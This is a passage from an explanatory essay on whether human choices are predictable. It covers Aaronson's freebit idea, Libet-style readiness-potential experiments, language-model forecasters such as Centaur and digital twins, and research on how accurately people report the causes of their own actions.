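Researchers make these maps by killing the animal, preserving its brain and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick. But Aaronson's predictor has to leave its subject alive. In 1932 the physicist Niels Bohr suggested that nobody could trace what single atoms do in a living animal without killing it. Today's mapping methods don't confirm this, because researchers kill the animal for practical reasons and don't record quantum states.

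### Findings that would decide the question

The best evidence for a clean digital layer would be a working copy. Researchers could record a living fly's neurons, map its brain after death, and build a model from the neurons and synapses alone. They could then test the model on recordings they hadn't used to build it, including the fly's responses when they switched particular neurons on or off. If the model's errors were no larger than the differences between repeated trials on the real fly, and those differences occurred with stable probabilities, details smaller than neurons and synapses would be adding only noise. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting matched recordings and brain maps from worms, fish and flies, and say that such data are still exceptionally rare.

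If the model failed, researchers could add receptor proteins, then other molecules, and see what improved it. If the model worked only after these additions, that would show that neurons and synapses aren't enough. Copying could still be possible if a machine could read the molecular details.

For the freebit picture to hold, quantum events would have to change what neurons do within a reasonable time and without leaving other traces. Some of the quantum states involved would have to lack any past macroscopic determinant, and their effects on the odds would have to survive the brain's ordinary noise. Aaronson says his theory fails if people turn out to be as predictable as comets, or if physicists can trace every relevant quantum state to something a forecaster could have measured. A simple description of the universe's initial state would also count against it, unless we remained uncertain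 about where in the universe we are.

He compares freebits to supersymmetry, a theory in particle physics whose supporters can always say that the missing particles will appear at higher energies. Supporters of freebits could likewise say that amplification takes longer than anyone has yet tested. But if a photon took a year to affect a decision, he thinks freebits would no longer serve the purpose he invented them for. Biologists and physicists can measure that delay without agreeing on what free will is, and in 2013 he thought they might know much more about the delay within fifty years.

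## How well people's choices are predicted now

Nobody can yet build the predictor that Aaronson describes, but researchers have tried for decades to predict smaller things, such as which button someone will press or how they will answer a survey. Their success rates are easy to misread, because even someone who knows nothing about a person will often guess correctly.

### What counts as a good success rate

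A forecaster should beat both chance and the best simple rule, such as always guessing the most common answer. Being right 75% of the time is very good if a question has ten equally popular answers, but poor if 80% of people give the same answer, because always guessing that answer would be right more often.

Aaronson once wrote a program that tried to guess which key a person would press next as they typed G and H in any order they liked. It found earlier places where the person had pressed the same last few keys and checked which key had usually followed. It was right about 70% of the time, because people are bad at being random. Anyone who forecasts key presses from a brain scan should be able to do better than that.

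How far ahead a machine can predict a decision matters too. Few people would feel less free if it could predict their decisions with 51% accuracy, or only a tenth of a second ahead, which Aaronson regards as the timescale of a reflex. Predicting them with 99% accuracy a minute ahead would be far more disturbing. Aaronson also wants to know whether the machine could predict his decisions better than his grandmother could.

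Many researchers also measure how consistently people answer, usually by asking them the same questions again two weeks later. Because people are harder to predict when their answers change, researchers often divide a forecaster's accuracy by this self-consistency and report the result as relative accuracy. If participants give the same answer only 80% of the time, a forecaster who is right 73% of the time has a relative accuracy of about 91%.

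Relative accuracy can overstate a forecaster's skill. If the most common answer is right 60% of the time and people repeat themselves 80% of the time, someone who always guesses that answer has a relative accuracy of 75% (60/80) without knowing anything about the individuals. Self-consistency is also not a true upper limit on accuracy. Nora, the tea drinker, repeats her choice only 58% of the time, so the friend who always guesses "tea" and is right 70% of the time has a relative accuracy of 121%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the accuracy of the best simple guess and self-consistency a forecaster closes.

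### Brain activity before a movement

In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the most famous study of brain activity before a decision. Participants flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). They watched a spot moving round a clock face and reported where it was when they first felt the intention to move. On average, a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, this was about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. Such reports may be unreliable, since people in *Action fluency and conscious intention* reported intentions more than a second before acting when researchers interrupted them to ask.

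Many people took Libet's result as proof that unconscious brain activity makes our decisions. Libet thought that people could still veto a movement after becoming aware of the intention to make it.

Libet looked back from movements that had already happened instead of predicting them, and Aaronson points out that this left it unclear how often the readiness potential appears without a movement. Suppose that a similar build-up occurs 100 times an hour, and a movement follows 20 of them. A researcher who looks back from the 20 movements will find a build-up every time, but a forecaster who predicts a movement at every build-up will be wrong 80% of the time. The readiness potential is also an average over many trials, and *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the voltage shifts in the expected direction on only about two thirds of them.

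In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues had participants lie in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and press a left or right button whenever they liked. From patterns in the scans, the researchers could predict each choice at least four seconds in advance with about 60% accuracy. That is a long lead time, but the predictions were right only about ten more times per 100 presses than guesses would be.

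Aaronson's program predicted choices better than Soon's team did with a scanner, though its task was probably easier because people could press its keys in quick succession. Soon's team left long gaps between trials to reduce the influence of earlier presses, and found that runs of the same button were about as common as in a random sequence. Aaronson suggests comparing the scanner's predictions with those of a program given only the earlier presses, using the same data for both.

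Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had recorded single neurons in twelve people with epilepsy performing a version of Libet's task. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in these patients for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons from a region involved in planning movements, the researchers could distinguish the period just before a decision from an earlier resting period on more than 80% of trials, 700 milliseconds before the time at which the patient reported deciding. This prediction was much more accurate than Soon's but came much closer to the decision. It was also a prediction that the patient was about to move, which the patient had already agreed to do at some point.

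In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had participants play a game against a computer that predicted their movements. Participants tried to press a pedal while a light was green, and the computer was programmed to turn the light red before they pressed, by detecting the readiness potential in real time. Participants could often cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the light turned red at least 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. With less notice they could no longer avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before completing the press.

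The start of a readiness potential therefore doesn't commit a person to moving, which counts against the popular idea that Libet had recorded the brain making an irrevocable decision. It doesn't rule out Aaronson's predictor, which can also use the red light as an input.

### Whether the readiness potential is mostly noise

In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential may not be a sign of a decision. When an experimenter asks people to move whenever they like, they have no external cue for when to move. Schurger's team suggested that the request keeps activity in the brain's movement areas fairly close to the level that triggers a movement, and that random fluctuations eventually push it past that level.

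In the model, the activity *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant push from the intention to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a fresh random number and *c* sets the size of the noise. Without the noise, the activity would settle at *I*/*k*, which is below the threshold, so the person would never move. With the noise, the activity fluctuates around that level and occasionally crosses the threshold.

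The activity usually has to climb for a while to reach the threshold, so recordings tend to show a rise just before each crossing. If a researcher aligns the recordings from hundreds of movements at the moment of movement and averages them, the other fluctuations cancel out and the rise remains. River floods caused by random rainfall would show the same pattern. Averaged over many floods, the water level rises smoothly for days beforehand, although most of the rain on those days would not have caused a flood by itself.

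Unlike the older account, the model predicts that when people must press a button as soon as they hear a sudden sound, those whose activity is already high by chance should respond fastest. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment that confirmed this. Before the fast responses, a slow voltage change began well ahead of the sound, even though the participants couldn't know when the sound would come. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later made the model more realistic by using noise that drifts slowly, as real brain activity does.

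The neuroscientists Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that the evidence for random fluctuations is so far only indirect, and that a model with no randomness in the build-up to a movement could explain the data in a similar way. Schurger's model is therefore not good evidence that the decisions behind these movements are undetermined.

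Two experiments from 2025 support different explanations of the readiness potential. *Probing for intentions* found that its early part doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move, which is what one would expect if it were mostly random fluctuation. But Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, varied what 36 people could expect to perceive when they pressed a button, and concluded that the readiness potential depends on the expected result. Random fluctuation alone wouldn't produce that dependence. The signal may combine fluctuation with real preparation, but nobody has yet established in what proportions.

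If Schurger is broadly right, a forecaster can't get much warning from the readiness potential, because when a rise begins she doesn't know whether it will reach the threshold or fade. But she could still work out the odds from the model. On Aaronson's view, a person whose movements followed such odds would be mechanistic, like a radioactive atom.

### Choices that people care about

People usually don't care much which finger they flex, so Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Eighteen people first rated a list of charities, then saw pairs of them and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks, the choice determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed.

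The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers did not find it before the deliberate ones. In the last second before the key press, 14 of the 18 participants showed a clear downward slope in voltage on arbitrary trials, and only five did on deliberate trials. This fits Schurger's model, since a person who prefers one charity doesn't need a random fluctuation to choose between them.

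Maoz and colleagues found no readiness potential before deliberate choices, but they call the evidence for its absence only moderate, and their sample was small. Researchers have since recorded stronger readiness potentials before rewarded decisions than before unrewarded ones, so the signal may not be limited to pointless choices. Maoz and colleagues' finding also comes from one electrode on top of the head, so deliberate choices may have early signs elsewhere in the brain.

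When money was at stake in the experiment, people's own ratings of the charities predicted their choices much better than any of the brain recordings did. People chose the charity they had rated higher 91% of the time (99% when the ratings were far apart and 83% when they were close). When the choice didn't matter, they chose the higher-rated charity only 52% of the time, which is about chance. Compatibilists would expect this pattern from people who act on their reasons.

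### Whether any of these experiments test free will

Some researchers think that experiments like Libet's don't bear on free will at all. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to take part, before the readiness potential began. Only the exact moment was left open, and they had no reason to care about it. If Ruth agrees to return the wallet within the next minute, and brain activity she is unaware of determines that she does it at the fortieth second, she has still decided for herself to return it.

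The philosopher Adina Roskies draws a similar conclusion from the newer account of the readiness potential. Neuroscience News' *Neuroscience Doesn't Undermine Free Will After All* quotes her as saying that the account explains the data "while undermining all the reasons to think it challenges free will".

No present experiment in this field, including those on deliberate choices, can show whether people have the freedom that libertarians care about. Like Ted, researchers can't replay a choice with exactly the same past to see whether it could have gone differently. Predicting choices correctly 60% or 80% of the time doesn't settle the question, because one would expect that rate either from undetermined choices with uneven odds or from determined choices that researchers can measure only roughly.

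The argument is less convincing for other ideas of freedom. Compatibilists think it matters whether a person's reasons control what she does, and the charity experiment is some evidence that they do. If experiments had shown that people's choices never depended on what they valued, compatibilists would have had to respond. On Aaronson's view, forecasting experiments address the right question but are still far too weak to answer it. In 2013 he thought neuroscience was "nowhere close" to showing that brains are predictable in the way computers are, and watching a few hundred neurons for less than a second doesn't change that.

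### Centaur

Researchers can also predict choices from behaviour alone, without measuring brain activity. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Meta's language model Llama and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and gradually learns which pays better. The resulting program, Centaur, receives everything the participant has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next response.

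The team tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. They took the logarithm of the probability Centaur had given to each actual response, then averaged these and reversed the sign:

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, while psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56 and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Since *e*^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person really did, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. (This is a geometric average, which punishes confident mistakes heavily.)

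Centaur could also predict choices in some experiments unlike those in its training. With three slot machines instead of two, its typical probability was about 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model that the researchers had fitted to the two-machine version. In a 2026 follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues confirmed on a much larger collection of experiments that Centaur's extra training helps with new tasks. This is an advance over models that each handle a single task, though a lot of behaviour remains unpredicted.

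In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) questioned how Centaur gets its results. They chose four tasks on which it did especially well and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". A person following that order would answer "J" every time, but Centaur went on predicting the original participants' choices, less accurately than before but still better than the specialised models. On two of the tasks, it still outperformed those models when Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of earlier choices. Centaur can predict much of what people choose from patterns in their recent choices, as Aaronson's key-press program does.

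Such patterns are legitimate evidence for forecasting, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that they are less useful for imitating a person from scratch. Suppose a participant choosing between two machines presses A fifty times, notices that B now pays better, and presses B fifty times. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that uses this rule to generate all the choices itself will press A forever.

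Namazova and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. When it received its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it often adapted weakly after the better machine changed, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left to benefit from what they learn, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same kind of task, finding that Centaur explored and earned about as much as people. The two teams haven't resolved the disagreement.

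According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. Other critics object mainly to calling it a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) grants that programs like it may predict people in experiments increasingly accurately. This objection doesn't apply to using Centaur as a forecaster, since Aaronson's predictor doesn't have to think as people do.

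### Simulating a particular person

Centaur learns about an individual only from that person's choices during the experiment. Other researchers give a language model detailed information about one person in advance and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They also answered long surveys, played games for money and repeated the tests two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model the interview, the survey answers or both, and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the test.

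The table shows how often each method gave exactly the same answer as the participant to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The last column shows what share of the gap between the most common answer and self-consistency each method closed.

| Method | Same answer | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | – |
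| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Language model given age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% | 66% |
| Language model given interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Language model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

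These forecasts are good and specific to the individual. The version with both interview and survey agreed with the real person 73% of the time, but with a generic simulation only 64% of the time. However, the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The decision trees, an older statistical method, did just as well as the prompted language model, although they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

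The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. In five games, participants made decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the sample's average choice was off by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues found that the simulations' choices tended to be closer than real people's to those that would maximise earnings. A two-hour interview about someone's life may reveal what they believe but not how they act when a choice costs them money.

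A larger test of digital twins was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Scores on this measure run high, since even random answers score 0.629.

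The twins scored 0.748. The language model scored 0.746 when given only basic facts such as age, income and political party, and 0.734 when given no information about the person. So nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random guessing required no information about the individual.

Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using basic facts and 0.08 using no information. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

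Newer results vary. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey. The twins reached 78.8% accuracy on the same generous measure and a correlation of 0.59, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. They answered held-out questions from the same survey used to build them, which is probably easier than responding to new experiments. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing, and found that most models gave estimates close to what one would guess about people in general. It warns that a low average error doesn't show that a forecast is about the individual.

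Personal details also barely helped to predict behaviour in psychology experiments. When Binz and colleagues (2026) gave language models facts such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire scores, the effect on accuracy ranged from very slightly harmful to very slightly helpful. This doesn't conflict with Park's results, because a person's politics are a much better guide to their views on government spending than to which slot machine they will try next.

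### Predicting a group without predicting its members

A forecaster can be right about a group and know almost nothing about anyone in it. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. If a forecaster assigns these answers to people at random in the same proportions, her total will be exactly right, but she will be right about only 52% of individuals on average. If she guesses yes for everyone, she will be right about 60% of individuals, but her total will be off by 40 percentage points.

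Simulations have been fairly good at predicting groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its method got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time. The simulated and real distributions of answers to opinion questions differed by an average variation distance of about 0.06. Aaronson uses variation distance to define a predictor, but here it compares the answers of whole populations, on types of survey included in the model's training, so the result doesn't show that the model could estimate any individual's probabilities.

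Group forecasts can fail too. The average answer of Peng's twins differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, so that average was about as reliable as asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 94% of outcomes. In Park's study, the simulations ranked five psychology experiments well by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made the effects nearly five times too large.

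Only forecasts about individuals bear on whether a person is free in Aaronson's sense. An insurer may know almost exactly how many drivers will crash next year without being able to say whether a particular driver will.

### How far this is from a behavioural copy

Park's simulations were close to the people they imitated by one measure. Out of 150 survey questions, the version that used both interview and survey data would miss about 41 of a participant's answers, while the participant would answer about 31 differently two weeks later. But a simulation's errors should also fall on the questions where the person wavers. A participant might waver about how much she trusts the press but never about whether to keep a stranger's money. A simulation that was right about the press and wrong about the money could have the same score as one that did the reverse.

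A behavioural copy would also have to give the right probabilities in every situation that Ruth might face, including ones that no survey covers. The simulations matched what people said much better than what they did with real money. Centaur often needs a person's real choices as input to keep its forecasts accurate, but a copy would have to stay accurate without them.

The failures of a program that has only the transcript of a two-hour interview don't show that people are unpredictable in principle. Aaronson's predictor may study its subject for years and also scan the brain.

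## How accurately people report the causes of their own actions

If people are wrong about why they do things, interviewing them is less useful to a forecaster, and to a libertarian who hopes that people can tell by introspection whether anything settled their choices. People explain their choices easily and usually sound sure of themselves. To test these explanations, psychologists set up situations in which they can work out what influenced a choice, then question the person who made it.

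### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report that nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

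Anyone who said she preferred her pair for its knit was wrong, because the other three pairs had the same knit. Nisbett and Wilson think people in this situation ask themselves what makes stockings good and give that as their reason, instead of recalling how they chose.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. On average, memorising a related pair raised the share who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

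The students' explanations may be more accurate than they look. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it after seeing the word pair didn't need the pair, and their mothers' detergent may well have been the reason. Nisbett and Wilson similarly accept that the influences they studied may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so people may often have been correct that something else mattered more.

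People also reported influences that had no effect. Among students who read a passage from a novel about a drowned baby, 86% said that a description of the baby's messy crib had added to its emotional impact, but students who read the passage without the description found it just as moving. In a third study, 55% of the people who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but it had not.

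Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and many they expected to fail did work, so they predicted the effects no better than the participants reported them.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier suggests that even a correct report may be a guess. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third later said that the moving cord had helped. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

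### Whether an onlooker could have given the same answer

Nisbett and Wilson argue that a correct explanation isn't evidence of introspection if an onlooker could have given it. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other women, who had seen no file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings.

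| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and onlookers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the onlookers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. For the other qualities, the readers' reports were almost worthless and closely matched the onlookers' guesses.

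Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the statistical tests were inappropriate and that a reanalysis of the same data showed clear evidence of access to mental processes. Averages can also hide accurate individual reports. If half the readers like the applicant more for spilling coffee and half like her less by the same amount, the average effect is zero. Even if every reader correctly reports that the spill affected their judgment, a researcher who compares the reports with that average will conclude that they are all mistaken.

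*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also disputes the comparison with onlookers, and argues that participants may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Agreement between readers and onlookers is ambiguous, because a reader who knows exactly why she rated the applicant as intelligent will agree with any onlooker who guesses well. The comparison is stronger evidence against introspective access when both groups are wrong in the same way, since someone with good access to her own reasons shouldn't repeat an onlooker's mistakes.

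Nisbett and Wilson never claimed to have shown that people can't be accurate. They wrote that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them mid-decision or coached them beforehand. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson acknowledged in 2002 that their 1977 claims had gone too far.

### An explanation from the half of the brain that didn't know

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half, which usually controls speech, receives visual information from the right side and moves the right hand. The right half does the same for the left side and the left hand. After the operation, an experimenter can show something to one half without the information reaching the other.

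In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to the pictures that went best with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which makes sense for clearing snow. The half of his brain that controlled speech had received only the image of the claw. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

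This is a clear case of confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. The experimenters knew why the patient's left hand had chosen the shovel, and that the speaking left half of his brain had no access to the reason. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", which produces explanations to fit whatever the person does.

The case doesn't show how often people with intact brains are wrong about the reasons for their choices. The operation had removed the patient's usual way of learning the real reason for his choice. He was wrong about why he had chosen the shovel, but the choice was sensible given something he had seen.

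### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect confabulation in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

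Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%). Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were no better at spotting a switch when the two women looked less alike. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

Some participants gave reasons that could only be about the woman they hadn't chosen, such as praising her dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as liking her smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Three raters, who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched, found the explanations of switched and unswitched choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. So listeners can't rely on a confident tone to tell a true explanation from a made-up one.

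Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers before asking them to try their favourite again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

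It is less clear that the participants were wrong about their own tastes. A man explaining why he likes the photograph in front of him will naturally mention something he likes in it. He is wrong about what happened a few seconds ago, but he may still find dark hair attractive. Most people also have little reason to remember which of two strangers they preferred, and it would be much harder to persuade someone that they had accepted a job they turned down.

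In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but had a trained interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. The interviewer steered them away from general explanations and back to the particular moment, including what they had looked at and felt. With this help, participants detected the switch 80% of the time. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it.

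That is a large improvement, and it is evidence that people can sometimes recover something about their choices. But people who spend several minutes describing how they chose a face will probably remember the face better, so noticing that the photograph is wrong doesn't show that their account of the decision is right.

### Feeling responsible for someone else's movement

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested whether people could feel that they had done something when somebody else had done it. In their 1999 "I Spy" experiment, each of 51 students sat opposite a person who was secretly working for the experimenters. Both rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. Afterwards the student rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed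 the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

The students also heard words such as "swan" through their headphones, which they thought were meant to distract them. On four trials, the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the toy the word named. The student heard the word 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Students rated forced stops as more intentional when they had heard the word one or five seconds beforehand. The average rating for all forced stops was 52, only slightly lower than the 56 they gave to stops the accomplice had left to them.

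Wegner proposes that people feel they willed an action when they think of it just beforehand, the thought matches the action, and nothing else seems to have caused it. A later summary by Wegner describes conscious will as "an indication that we think we have caused an action". On this view, the feeling comes from interpreting what happened, and the real causes of the action are unconscious.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. The accomplice couldn't always force the stop in time, so the researchers had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students at each interval, and the effect of timing was not far past the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students knew they were sharing the mouse, which may be why they gave middling ratings even to stops they were free to make.

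*Conscious intention* discusses the study as apparent evidence that people can think they intended something when they didn't. But many students told the experimenters they had been looking for the toys they heard named. A student who is looking for the swan and feels the board stop on it may be right that she intended to stop there. Her mistake would be about who stopped the cursor, which is easy to get wrong when two people have their hands on the same board.

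Related experiments support the more modest claim that thinking about an event beforehand can make people feel responsible for it. In *Everyday magical powers* (2006), people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if researchers had first led them to think badly of that person. Spectators who imagined a basketball player succeeding were more likely to feel they had helped the player. In other experiments, people felt some control over another person's arms when they heard matching words before the movements.

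People can also fail to recognise what they have done. Wegner and Valerie Fuller asked students to answer easy questions for a partner by sensing tiny movements in the partner's fingers. The partner was an accomplice and couldn't hear the questions. The students answered 87% of them correctly, so the knowledge must have been their own, yet they gave the partner 37% of the credit.

*The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review, finds that only a few studies support Wegner's theory. The main rival theory is that the brain predicts what each movement will feel like and compares the prediction with the actual sensation. A close match makes the movement feel like one's own. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) concludes that inference after the event can't easily replace this process, and that a good theory will need both. If so, the feeling of acting is partly a signal from the system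 that produces movement, although other information can distort it.

### When people think they decided

Libet argued that brain activity comes before the conscious intention to move. His argument relies on people's reports of where the spot on his clock was when they first felt the urge to move. The spot circled the 60-division dial every 2.56 seconds, so an error of one division equaled about 43 milliseconds. On average, people placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active.

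Libet also tested how well people could use the clock by having them time a light touch on the skin. They tended to place it about 50 milliseconds too early. He could correct these reports because he knew when the touch had occurred, but nobody has an independent record of when someone felt an urge.

Researchers can, however, check whether a report depends on events that came too late to affect the urge. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham (2009) had people press a button and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds afterwards, which made the press seem to have happened later than it did. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after the movement had begun. A decision made then couldn't have started the movement, so something was wrong with the times they reported.

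In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video that was sometimes delayed by 120 milliseconds. The delay made them report deciding 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham conclude that people mostly infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted, and that perceiving an earlier brain event could have only a small influence on the time they report.

The video result better supports a weaker conclusion, that people judge when they made a decision partly from what they see. If they relied only on what they saw, a 120-millisecond delay in the video should have shifted their reports by 120 milliseconds, but it shifted them by only 37% of that. The rest of the judgment may come from feeling the hand move or from some memory of deciding, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

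*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a different way to shift people's reports of when they intended to move. Hakwan Lau and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to stimulate a brain area involved in preparing movements, 200 milliseconds after people had moved. The pulse made them report an earlier time for their intention.

The beeps and video shifted the reported time of intention by much less than the roughly 350 milliseconds that Libet found between the start of the readiness potential and the reported intention, so these results don't show that the conscious decision came first. But they make Libet's gap hard to interpret. If people partly reconstruct the time of their intention after they have moved, Libet compared a brain signal with an estimate whose error is unknown.

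People may even mistake a failure to stop for a decision to act. *Free will debates* describes experiments by Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass in which participants started to prepare a movement, then sometimes had to stop it and sometimes could choose whether to go ahead. In some cases, participants said they had freely chosen to act when their reaction times suggested that they had simply failed to stop.

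### How strong the evidence for unnoticed influences is

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers are too quick to call an influence unconscious. To test this well, researchers must ask people about the information that guided their decision while they can still remember it, using questions sensitive enough to pick up whatever they know.

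In a 1997 gambling experiment, players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Players seemed to start avoiding the bad decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. When other researchers later used the same task and asked more detailed questions, they found that players who chose well usually knew enough about the decks to justify their choices.

Newell and Shanks also had a good reply to the stockings study. Shoppers may look at the pairs from left to right and keep the latest one unless it seems worse than the one before. Position then matters only because it affects the order in which they look. A shopper would be correct to deny that she chose a pair because it was on the right, since she would have followed the same rule if she had been handed the pairs one at a time. She would still be wrong to say that her pair was better made. Nisbett and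 Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect.

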